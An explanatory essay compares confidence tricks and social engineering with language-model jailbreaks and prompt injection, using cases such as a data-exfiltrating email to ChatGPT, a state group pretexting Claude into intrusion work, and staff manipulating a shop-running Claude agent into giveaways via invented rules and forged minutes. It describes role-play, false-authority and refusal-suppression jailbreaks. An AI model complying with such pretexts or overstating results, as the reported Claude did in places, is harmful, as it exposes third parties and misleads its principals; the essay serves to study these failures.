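# Social engineering, confidence tricks and language-model jailbreaks: what being deceived shows about understanding

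## Cons, social engineering and jailbreaks, and the question about understanding

A confidence trick, or con, is a fraud in which the trickster wins the victim's trust and then exploits it. Unlike the victim of a robbery, the victim of a con hands over the money willingly. In the Spanish Prisoner, a con in use by the early nineteenth century, the trickster invents a rich man jailed in Spain under a false name and asks the victim to put up money for his release in return for a large reward later. Emails that promise a share of an inaccessible fortune in exchange for a small advance fee use the same plot.

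Social engineering, which is closely related to the con, means manipulating people into giving access, information or money instead of breaking technical defences. The narrowest definition in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The widest includes fraud and unauthorised access, and describes the attacker associating with a person "to gain confidence and trust", which is very nearly the definition of a con. In practice, a con usually ends when the attacker gets the money, while social engineering is often one step in a longer attack, such as a phone call to obtain a password that is later used for theft.

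Since about 2023 people have used similar methods on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on an enormous body of writing to generate text. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. The person typing is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an assistant to sort her mailbox, where one message contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger.

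In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace prompt injection to a design in which data and instructions reach the model through one channel. An office worker can tell her manager's memo from a flyer someone pushed under the door, but a model receives both in a single stream of text, with little besides wording and formatting to distinguish instructions from data.

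Writers disagree on where prompt injection ends and jailbreaking begins. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short January 2024 note on an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue, Willison objected that NIST had classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The philosopher Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, also uses "prompt injection attacks" for what most people would call jailbreaks. The distinction is useful because obeying instructions in a stranger's email is a different kind of mistake from obeying the user too readily.

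### How a model learns to refuse, and how conversation gets past it

Language models learn to refuse requests late in training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of text. The resulting network has no particular tendency to refuse anything. As Millière points out, it is likely to write a dangerous manual if given the manual's title.

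Developers then put the model through two more rounds of training. In instruction fine-tuning, they train it to follow instructions, using requests paired with good responses. In preference fine-tuning, they train it to favour the kinds of responses that people judge better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour, sample several responses to each and have people compare them. They train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model until its responses score well with the second. People usually judge the responses on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

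Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when helping would do harm, and many jailbreaks create that conflict. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early account of why refusal training fails, calls this "competing objectives". In one of its examples, refusal suppression, the attacker tells the model not to use the usual phrases of a refusal. Training in following instructions then makes those phrases less likely, which also makes the refusal that would have followed them less likely. The paper's other explanation is that refusal training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model may have learned a cipher or a rare language well enough to respond in it, although its refusal training included no examples in either.

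Millière draws a harsher conclusion. He argues that preference fine-tuning leaves the unwanted abilities in place and makes them harder to reach, so the response depends on whichever disposition the wording of the prompt activates most strongly. The first half of his argument has some support from work he cites, in which such training mainly changed the first few tokens of the response.

None of that explains why flattery or a claim to high office should help an attacker. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that classic persuasion techniques raised the compliance rate (the share of trials in which the target does what is requested) of three recent models. They suggest that human writing is full of people deferring to experts, returning favours and sticking to what they have started, that models learn these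 patterns along with the language, and that human raters then reward responses that feel polite and cooperative. They consider this the most plausible explanation but did not test it.

More training helps. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), every training method the researchers tried made models significantly safer against jailbreaks, though one of the most effective also reduced helpfulness more. Newer models are harder to sway than older ones. But Lennart Meincke, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, said he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

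Some jailbreaks look nothing like a con. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which a search algorithm finds a string of characters that makes the model comply, and others that use Morse code or split-up words. The comparison with people holds only for jailbreaks that one person could have tried on another over the telephone.

### Five tactics and seven principles

Pretexting is inventing an identity or situation that makes a request look legitimate. For example, a man with a clipboard tells a receptionist he has come to read the water meter, and she lets him into the basement.

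False authority is claiming a rank, office or expertise that the target tends to obey. For example, a caller tells the night porter that he is the regional director and wants the alarm code. This is also a pretext, but it works by making refusal look like insubordination, whereas the meter reader's pretext works by making the request look routine.

Role-play puts the request inside a staged or fictional scene where the usual rules seem not to apply. For example, a stranger at a training day suggests acting out a call to the help desk and asks an employee to play herself and give her real password.

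Incremental commitment means getting someone to agree to a small request and then to larger ones. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. For example, a new neighbour might borrow a ladder, then the car for an hour, then the car for a week, and never return it.

Urgency is time pressure that discourages the target from checking. For example, a scammer texts a parent from an unknown number, signs with their daughter's name, and asks for rent money before the landlord's office closes in ten minutes.

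All five have counterparts among jailbreaks. Vassilev and colleagues list role-play as a standard manual method, and describe an attack that starts with harmless-looking requests and escalates over many turns. Millière discusses prompts that invoke a fictional developer mode (roughly, false authority), pose as a teacher preparing a class, or plead an emergency. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, whereas early ones could be plain commands on a web page.

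Psychologists had listed such pressures long before chatbots existed. The most familiar list comes from Robert Cialdini, who wrote *Influence*. In an interview with him published by the payroll company Paychex (2021), the host went through six principles and noted that a new book had added a seventh, unity. Meincke and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested all seven on language models.

| Principle | Why people say yes | Tactic it covers |
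|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | They feel bound to return a favour | None directly; an opening favour can prepare an incremental commitment |
| Commitment and consistency | They want to act in line with what they have already said or done | Incremental commitment |
| Social proof, or consensus | They take their cue from what comparable people do | None directly; it can make a pretext more believable |
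| Liking | They prefer to cooperate with people they like | None directly; it helps a con artist to win trust |
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | False authority |
| Scarcity | They value what is rare or running out | Urgency, when the scarce thing is time |
| Unity | They favour people who share their identity | Pretexting, when the invented identity is a relative or colleague |

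Scarcity and urgency are less closely linked than the table suggests. According to a summary of the principles on Stafforini's website, people want more of what is "dwindling in availability", which fits the last seat on a flight better than a shouted deadline. Meincke and colleagues connected the two by giving the model a countdown to a system shutdown.

Role-play has no row of its own, and pretexting has only part of one, because Cialdini's list consists of reasons for agreeing, none of which requires a lie. A real doctor, for example, relies on authority every working day. Pretexting and role-play instead change what the target takes the situation to be, and the target then agrees for the ordinary reasons.

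### One bank clerk, three mistakes

Suppose a bank clerk pays £3,000 from Mrs Okafor's account to a man who has no right to it. The bank's records would be the same in each of the following versions.

In one version the man asks the clerk to "cash this against Okafor". The clerk is a week into the job and does not know the phrase. He thinks the man wants large notes changed into small ones, and counts out the money without realising that it is coming from Okafor's account. In this case the target has misunderstood the request.

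In another, the clerk knows he is making a withdrawal from Mrs Okafor's account, but the man has shown him a forged letter that authorises a son to act for his mother. The clerk understands the request but has a false belief about who is asking, or why. Had the letter been genuine, paying would have been right.

Or the clerk sees that the signature does not match and knows the rule is to ring Mrs Okafor. But the man raises his voice and mentions his friendship with the branch manager, the queue is getting longer, and the clerk pays. This is knowing compliance, in which the target recognises that the act is wrong or risky and does it anyway, so giving the clerk more information would not have saved the £3,000.

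Real cases can be hard to tell apart. A clerk may half suspect the letter but not check it, and urgency works largely by preventing that check. The distinction still matters for what the bank should do next, since training in the bank's jargon would fix the first case but not the others. OpenAI compares an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending email) to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Strangers may mislead the worker, which is a case of false belief, or place the worker under duress, which is a case of knowing compliance. OpenAI's remedy is to cap what the worker can give away. This is sensible because it works without anyone finding out which mistake occurred, but for the same reason we can't learn anything from it about the worker's mind.

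It is harder to tell whether a model recognised a problem. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they respond, and Millière found cases in which DeepSeek R1's reasoning included a safety concern but its response complied with the request anyway. This resembles the clerk who saw the bad signature, but Millière also thinks that the concern had little effect on the response. If so, it is weak evidence that the model recognised a problem.

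### What "understanding" can mean

The clerk who misread the phrase didn't grasp the words, and could not have said what the man was asking for. The clerk with the forged letter grasped the words and most of the situation (who is asking, what they are after, what will happen next), but he was wrong on one point. The clerk who gave in to shouting grasped both, but his judgement failed, meaning his ability to weigh the considerations and act on the result. People use "understand" for all three, and "he didn't understand what he was doing" can start as a remark about the clerk's judgement and become a claim about his grasp of the words without anyone noticing.

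A person can be wrong about one fact and still have an excellent general understanding of how banks, letters and sons work. Lacking that understanding would be a much larger gap. Thacker, in *Jailbreaking Humans vs Jailbreaking LLMs*, an early comparison of the two, suspected that models have this larger gap, in that they miss the context of the whole system, including how and why people are using it. He predicted that very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would end jailbreaks, but allowed that he might be wrong, since people still get scammed every day. Longer windows would at best make room for the missing context, without supplying it.

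Millière instead attributes the problem to judgement. He argues that a model that falls for an absurd cover story can readily identify the story as odd when asked about it directly, so the failure lies in weighing the request to help against the reasons to refuse. He thinks people do better because they can stop and deliberate, at least when nobody is rushing them.

There is less dispute about human targets. *Social Engineering (security)*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, attributes susceptibility to circumstances such as workload and unclear roles, not simply to intelligence or education. Writers often take the answer about models' understanding as given. Meincke and colleagues list among their takeaways that models mirror human compliance "despite lacking subjective experience or understanding", but do not specify which kind of understanding they mean.

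Hardly anyone concludes that a person understands nothing because they fell for these tactics, so why conclude that about a language model that falls for the same ones?

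## Case reports of people and AI systems caught by the same tactics

### Pretexting by telephone and by prompt

In 1978 Stanley Rifkin, a computer contractor, stole $10.2 million from Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles with a few phone calls. Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who became a security consultant, retold the theft with William Simon in *The Art of Deception* (2002). Rifkin's work took him into the room where clerks wired money to other banks, and there he read the day's security code off a slip of paper. He then called the wire room from a pay phone and said he was Mike Hansen of the international department. When the clerk asked for his office number and the code, he gave her both. He told her to send the money to New York, to be credited to a bank in Zurich.

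She then asked for an internal settlement number, which he had not expected. He said he would check and ring back, phoned another department pretending to be from the wire room, and got the number. When he rang back with it, she sent the money.

The clerk knew exactly what she was doing with the $10.2 million and completed every identity check the bank had given her, but she was wrong about who was calling. Her judgement is hard to fault, because the bank itself treated knowing the code as proof of being an employee.

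A much larger operation in 2025 began with a similar lie. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. A human operator first named a target, such as a technology company or a government agency. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests.

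The operators' software then split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person then reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the person spent two to ten minutes on this review, while Claude's work took one to four hours. Afterwards Claude collected login details, tried them on other systems, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value.

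Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group targeted about thirty organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company eventually detected the attack because it was so sustained, and banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

Anthropic calls the cover story "role-play", but it was a pretext, since the operators presented the security firm as real. This looks like a case of false belief. Companies do pay outsiders to attack their systems and report vulnerabilities, and much of this work would have been acceptable under a genuine contract. But a human tester would normally expect to see that contract, and Anthropic mentions no proof beyond the operators' word.

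Some of the jobs also fit the story badly, since a defensive test has little use for ranking stolen files by intelligence value. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude handled the pieces without access to the wider plan. But the company also reports that Claude kept track of operations across sessions lasting several days, so it had access to at least some of the pieces together. The report reproduces none of the conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever expressed doubt and carried on, which would look more like knowing compliance.

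The model that accepted the story was finding and exploiting weaknesses in the systems of large organisations, so lack of technical skill is a poor explanation for why the story worked. The model was unreliable in other ways, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

### False authority in a restaurant and an inbox

On 9 April 2004, Donna Summers, an assistant manager at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, answered a call from a man who claimed to be a police officer. He told her that he was investigating the theft of a purse or wallet and that the thief worked at the restaurant. Summers thought his description matched Louise Ogborn, an eighteen-year-old who had just finished her shift. In *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009), Judge Acree of the Kentucky Court of Appeals described what happened over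 the next three-plus hours.

The caller told Ogborn that her managers could search her in the office, or she could be arrested and searched at the police station. She agreed to the office search. Summers, following his instructions, had her undress a little at a time, then took her clothes and phone out of the room. The caller then asked for a male employee to sit with her, and Summers fetched a cook, Jason Bradley. Bradley talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work.

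The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. She left him largely alone with Ogborn for nearly two hours, and he followed the caller's instructions, even sexually assaulting her. Ogborn objected throughout and asked to leave. After Nix had gone, Summers handed the phone to a maintenance worker, Tom Simms. He and several colleagues concluded that the call was a fraud. According to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?*, Summers realised this when her own manager answered the phone and said she had been asleep.

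Nix went to prison. Summers accepted a misdemeanour conviction without admitting guilt. In October 2006, a jury acquitted the only man charged with making the call, as the Louisville television station WHAS11 reported.

Summers clearly had a false belief about the caller, and Acree wrote that she had been "duped into serving as an unwitting accomplice". But the false belief can't fully explain what she did, because even a genuine police officer would have had no business directing a strip search by telephone. Unlike the bank clerk with the forged letter, Summers would still have been wrong if the caller had been who he claimed to be.

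Summers's judgement also failed. Whether she complied knowingly depends on how far she recognised that the search was wrong, and the evidence is mixed. The managers were somewhat sympathetic to Ogborn's pleas but refused them, though Summers did not learn of the assault until later. The jury found that neither she nor the other assistant manager on duty had been negligent. The expert witnesses all attributed such events to a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority.

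The two men who resisted had different reasons. Bradley objected to what was happening in the room, which he could do without knowing who was on the phone. Simms and his colleagues doubted the caller. Either objection would have stopped the search if Summers had acted on it.

McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police. Its legal department kept records of similar hoaxes at other restaurants, but Acree found evidence that management had deliberately chosen not to warn managers about them. An employee who has learned to cooperate with the police, with no exception for people who only claim to be police, is in much the same position as a model that has learned to follow instructions.

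In 2025 outside security researchers told OpenAI about an attack on ChatGPT that used a single email. Most of the email reads like an ordinary follow-up to an office meeting, with a short list of staffing tasks. Further down, the sender states that the reader's assistant tool has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system" at an address in the message. In testing, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails and check every source on the process for new employees.

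The sender claims no rank, but feigns authority by using official-sounding words and suggesting that someone has already approved the transfer. The restaurant caller could listen to Summers and adjust his story for three hours, while the email had to work as written.

ChatGPT may have falsely believed that the user's employer had set up such a system and authorised the assistant to use it. If that had been true, sending the details might have been fine. It may also have made a basic misunderstanding and taken a sentence in somebody's email as part of the job the user had given it. The user's instruction to check every source makes this more likely, since she had roughly asked it to follow up whatever the emails mentioned.

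The 50 per cent figure complicates both explanations. The same email and request sometimes produced a leak and sometimes didn't, so ChatGPT did not interpret the email the same way every time. Nobody can know whether Summers would have obeyed the same caller on another afternoon. Bradley and Simms show that responses varied between people, which is different from one person's response varying between occasions.

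OpenAI adds that filters for malicious messages usually miss emails like this one, because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its own safeguard, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to an outside party. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. A restaurant could have had a similar safeguard, such as a rule against searching an employee on a caller's word.

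### Role-play, hidden and open

The linguist David Maurer interviewed confidence tricksters and described the most elaborate form of their tricks, the big store, in *The Big Con* (1940). A big store is a fake business, often a betting parlour or a stockbroker's office, in which everyone except the victim is an accomplice.

The gang first looks for someone with money, often a traveller. One member, the roper, makes friends with him and introduces him to another, the insideman, who claims to have a dishonest way of making a fortune, such as getting racing results before the bookmakers do. The victim makes a small bet and wins, a stage that con men called the convincer. The gang works out how much he can raise and sends him home to fetch it. He then stakes everything at the big store and loses it through what looks like a blunder.

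After that the gang has to get rid of the victim, and it bribes the police in case he complains. In one version the insideman pretends to shoot the roper, who bites on a small bladder of blood. The victim thinks he has seen a murder and is glad to get away.

The victim is wrong about nearly everything in the room. He knows he is taking part in a fraud, but he thinks the bookmaker is the one losing money. His part in the fraud helps the gang, because he can't report the loss without admitting to it.

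In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Reddit users were sharing early role-play jailbreaks that told the model to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character with none of ChatGPT's restrictions. Later versions added a points system in which the character lost points for refusing. In 2023, users had chatbots play a dead grandmother whose bedtime stories contained forbidden technical instructions.

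Those prompts are now obsolete, and developers can block a particular trick once they know about it, but the general method has lasted longer. In January 2026, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, that a chatbot that refuses to give dangerous instructions might still put them in a story.

A big store con works only if the victim doesn't know it is staged. In the DAN and grandmother jailbreaks, the user told the model that the character was invented but hid what he meant to do with the text. The model's mistake was therefore not a false belief about the character. Instructions that work in a manual will usually also work when a fictional grandmother recites them.

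*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) describes the norms that developers want models to follow, and its description helps to locate the mistake. Models should be honest when someone asks for facts, but this norm is looser when someone asks for creative fiction. The harmlessness norm does not loosen in the same way, and a model should refuse a risky task whether or not the user intends harm. A model that followed both norms could have the grandmother tell untrue stories, but not give accurate instructions for something dangerous.

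That leaves two explanations. The model may have misunderstood, treating a request for instructions as a request for a story. Or it may have complied knowingly, registering that the content was dangerous but producing it because the story made it more likely to comply. The published prompts and replies don't show which happened, and different models may have failed in different ways.

Schneier and Raghavan imagine someone arriving at a drive-through restaurant with a camera crew and asking the worker to hand over the cash as part of a commercial. This is a closer human comparison to the grandmother prompts than the big store is. The worker would know that people were acting but would falsely believe that the robbery was only an act, whereas the victim of a big store falsely believes that nothing is staged. In both the commercial and the grandmother prompts, the danger comes from handing over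 something real during a pretend scene.

Staging a scene for a model also takes much less. A big store needed premises, props and a cast, while a chatbot has only text to go by. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a chatbot will answer no if asked whether a restaurant worker should give all the money to a customer, but it has no way to distinguish running the restaurant's till from answering a hypothetical question.

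### Small steps and large losses

A fraud known as pig butchering follows much the same steps as Maurer's big store, except that the store is a website. A stranger strikes up a friendship online and, after some weeks, mentions an investment. The victim puts in a little money, and the site shows a profit. He may be able to withdraw some of it. He then puts in more, but when he tries to withdraw a large sum, he finds he has to pay a fee first.

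According to US prosecutors, Shan Hanes, the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, first put his own money into what he thought was a cryptocurrency investment. He later took money from his church, a local investment club and his daughter's college savings. In 2023 he wired $47.1 million of the bank's money to the fraudsters behind it within weeks. The bank failed that summer, and in August 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

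Hanes had a false belief about the investment, but he must have known he was embezzling, since he ran the bank and knew whose money it held. The earlier payments also gave him a reason to make the later ones, because stopping would have meant accepting that the money was gone.

The psychologist Stephen Greenspan studied gullibility, and his book *Annals of Gullibility* came out at the end of 2008, just as the financier Bernard Madoff was arrested for running a vast investment fraud. Greenspan wrote the next month that he had lost about 30 per cent of his retirement savings in the fraud. He had invested through a fund recommended by people he trusted, and Madoff's years of steady reported returns served as the convincer. Greenspan knew what a fraud was, but he too had a false belief, that this investment was legitimate.

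In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Under the name Claudius, Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the chat program Slack. It lost money by granting small favours. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked it into issuing a series of discount codes, which other customers then used to argue down prices they had already been quoted. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become an office craze.

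One employee asked why Claudius offered staff a 25 per cent discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius appears to have complied knowingly, since it had acknowledged the problem before causing it again, but it may instead have forgotten, which would be a different mistake. The full history of the shop was too long for the model to process at once, so it relied on notes for anything it needed later. It may no longer have had the conversation available when the next customer asked for a discount.

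Claudius refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. It gave in mostly on small matters where agreeing seemed friendly.

For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a supervising agent named Seymour Cash as chief executive. Anthropic reports in *Project Vend* (2025) that discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it introduced Seymour. That figure overstates the improvement, because Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it rejected them, and refunds tripled.

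Staff also manipulated Claudius through a series of requests, each only slightly larger than the one before. While Claudius was running a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. He offered no evidence, but Claudius believed him. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, although the vote had only been about the name.

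Reporters tested the shop more thoroughly in late 2025, when Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal try both versions in its newsroom. The columnist Joanna Stern reported that the older version kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but followed them less strictly once nearly seventy journalists had joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually declared a giveaway that was supposed to last one day.

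A colleague, Rob Barry, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and demanded that it stop charging. He had made the rule up. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt.

The newer version, with Seymour in charge, at first refused such requests. Long then returned with two forgeries, a document describing the shop as a company whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff, and the minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

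The forged papers produced a false belief in the model. If the board had really decided to end sales for profit, ending them would have been right. The messages about the Soviet machine are harder to classify, because Long offered the model a role and persisted until the model adopted it.

It is also unclear how much incremental commitment contributed to the newsroom's success. The one-day giveaway may have made a permanent one easier to accept, but Barry secured the permanent one by inventing a rule, which might have worked without the earlier giveaway. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested instead that as messages piled up, the model had more text to keep track of and could more easily lose track of its original instructions. Hanes had losses to recover and a reputation to protect, whereas nothing in the accounts of the shop suggests that Claudius was trying to recover its earlier losses.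 The model in the newsroom also had fewer safeguards than the version of Claude that ordinary customers use.

Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful caused many of the problems, because the models made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This fits the discounts better than it fits another episode from the same shop, in which an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the idea, but Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. Learning about the law was enough to solve that problem, whereas Claudius already had all the facts it needed about the staff discount, and they helped only briefly.

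### Urgency and the missing check

Charlotte Cowles wrote a personal-finance column for *The Cut*, a *New York* magazine website. In February 2024, she described there how she had put $50,000 in a shoe box and handed it to a stranger.

The first caller claimed to work for Amazon, told her about suspicious purchases in her name, and passed her to a supposed investigator at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The investigator knew part of her social security number and told her that criminals had used her identity in serious crimes. A third caller claimed to be from the CIA. The callers told her that she was in danger and must not tell anyone, including her husband.

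The callers kept her on the phone for hours. When she wanted proof, one of them rang her from what appeared to be the agency's number, which fraudsters can fake. They told her that the government was about to freeze her accounts and that she should take out enough cash to live on. She withdrew the money, and that afternoon she gave it in a box to someone in a car outside her home.

Cowles had false beliefs about every person she spoke to. She also had moments of doubt, and the callers succeeded mainly by keeping her from acting on them. A few minutes with her husband or a lawyer might have stopped the scam, but the callers prevented that conversation by insisting on secrecy and rushing her.

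In March 2025, a single email deceived Troy Hunt, a security specialist who runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have appeared in a data breach. Hunt was tired and jet-lagged when he opened the email, which seemed to come from Mailchimp, the service he used for his newsletter. It said that Mailchimp had restricted his account after a spam complaint. He followed the link and entered his password and a one-time code. He realised his mistake almost at once, but within minutes the attackers had copied his mailing list of about 16,000 addresses.

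Hunt published an account of it the same day. He noticed afterwards that his password manager had not auto-filled his details, as it would have on the real site. He admired the email for creating just enough urgency. He too held a false belief, for about as long as it takes to log in. He knew enough to recognise the message as fake, and on most days he probably would have.

It is harder to find an incident in which urgency was the main reason an AI agent complied. The email to ChatGPT contained a deadline, but it was for some job descriptions and had nothing to do with the theft. Schneier and Raghavan list a false sense of urgency among the tricks that work on models, but they don't give a case. The clearest example so far comes from an experiment in which Meincke and colleagues used a countdown to a system shutdown.

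One possible reason for the shortage is that urgency works on people by making them skip a check they would otherwise make, and many AI agents have no such check. A worker who is unsure about a strange request can ask her boss, but Schneier and Raghavan think a model "will just make the call". In the first phase of Anthropic's shop, Claudius immediately gave customers low prices and optimistic delivery dates, although nobody was hurrying it.

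One of the most effective changes in the second phase was to make Claudius look up costs and delivery times before replying to a request for a new product. Prices and waiting times increased but became more realistic. Anthropic described this as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters. Bureaucracy could also have helped Cowles, for example if her bank had held any cash withdrawal of that size until the next day.

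### Missing failures and mixed tactics

According to WHAS11, detectives believed that the restaurant caller had brought about at least seventy strip searches by telephone, in as many as thirty states. Nobody knows how many managers hung up on him, and the court records are compatible with very different rates of obedience. If he made a hundred calls, most managers obeyed a stranger who claimed to be a policeman, but if he made seven thousand, only about one in a hundred did.

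The AI cases have the same gap. OpenAI gives a success rate for one email with one request from the user, but researchers reported that email because it worked. The company also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail. Anthropic mentions that Claudius refused some requests but doesn't say how many. The journalists were trying to break the shop, so they had little reason to write about the bad purchases it refused to make. Schneier and Raghavan judge that current models are far more gullible than people, but these cases don't establish how often either is deceived.

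The victims who publish are also unusual. Cowles, Hunt and Greenspan all write for an audience, and had the confidence to describe an embarrassing mistake in public. Someone with less education and no readers is less likely to leave an account, and may be too ashamed to tell the police. So the cases show that competent people can be deceived, but not whether competence makes it less likely. Companies also choose what to publish. In its espionage report, for example, Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude valuable for defence.

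These reports contain almost no clear cases of misunderstanding, probably more because of how con artists work than how their targets think. A con artist needs the victim to understand the request, because a clerk who doesn't know what a wire transfer is can't be tricked into making one. If someone loses money because he misheard an instruction, people call it an accident rather than a con.

A case report also cannot show which tactic was responsible. The caller to Mount Washington gave a false identity, claimed police authority, proceeded in small steps and threatened an immediate arrest, all in one telephone call. It would take an experiment to find out whether Summers would have obeyed if one of those tactics had been missing.

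## Experiments on how people comply with authority, small steps and pressure

Psychologists began testing these pressures in the early 1960s, more than forty years before the call to Mount Washington. Their experiments counted both the people who obeyed and those who refused. But some of the most famous experiments changed several details at once, or none, so they can't separate the effect of one tactic from that of another.

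### Obedience at the shock machine

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported on 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, Connecticut. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and they thought they had volunteered for a study of memory at Yale University.

Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but was working for Milgram. They drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher". A stern man in a grey technician's coat, actually a school biology teacher, then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

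The real volunteer read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. For each mistake, he pressed a switch that was supposed to give the learner an electric shock, one step stronger every time. The machine had 30 switches, in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but the volunteer had felt a real one of 45 volts on his wrist.

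At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that. Whenever the volunteer balked, the experimenter used up to four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the volunteer still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

In Milgram's obedience experiment, none of the 40 participants stopped before 300 volts, and 26 continued to the 450-volt maximum. Milgram had described the experiment to fourteen psychology students at Yale and asked how many people in a hundred would reach the end, and the highest guess was three.

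The experimenter had no power to punish the men for refusing, and they would keep their $4.50 fee whatever happened. Many sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their skin. An observer saw a confident businessman become a stuttering wreck within twenty minutes, mutter "Oh God, let's stop it", and obey to the end.

Milgram called the cover story a pretext. The experimenter's authority was false too, but he worked in a real laboratory at a famous university, and Milgram thought this made people more likely to obey. A uniform can have a similar effect in the street. In a 1974 experiment by Leonard Bickman, passers-by obeyed a man dressed as a guard more often than a man in ordinary clothes, whether or not he stayed to watch them.

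The famous 65 per cent obedience rate comes from only one version of Milgram's experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent went to the highest shock. Obedience depended on how legitimate, direct and consistent the experimenter was, how close he and the learner were to the participant, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about one participant in five went to the end, and some gave weaker shocks than they reported.

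Ethical rules now prevent American researchers from repeating Milgram's whole experiment, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated only part of it. In one of Milgram's later versions, the learner first demanded to be let out at 150 volts, and 79 per cent of the people who continued past that point went all the way to 450. Burger therefore stopped his 70 participants at 150 volts and recorded whether they were ready to continue. In his basic condition 70 per cent were, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. If 79 per cent of those people had also gone to the end, about 55 per cent of the participants in that condition would have given the highest shock.

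That last step is an extrapolation, and Elms (2009), who had worked as Milgram's research assistant, asked how closely Burger had replicated the original. Burger had also screened out volunteers who seemed likely to find the experience too upsetting. In another of his conditions, participants first saw someone else refuse. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this did not significantly reduce obedience, although group pressure did reduce it in Milgram's series.

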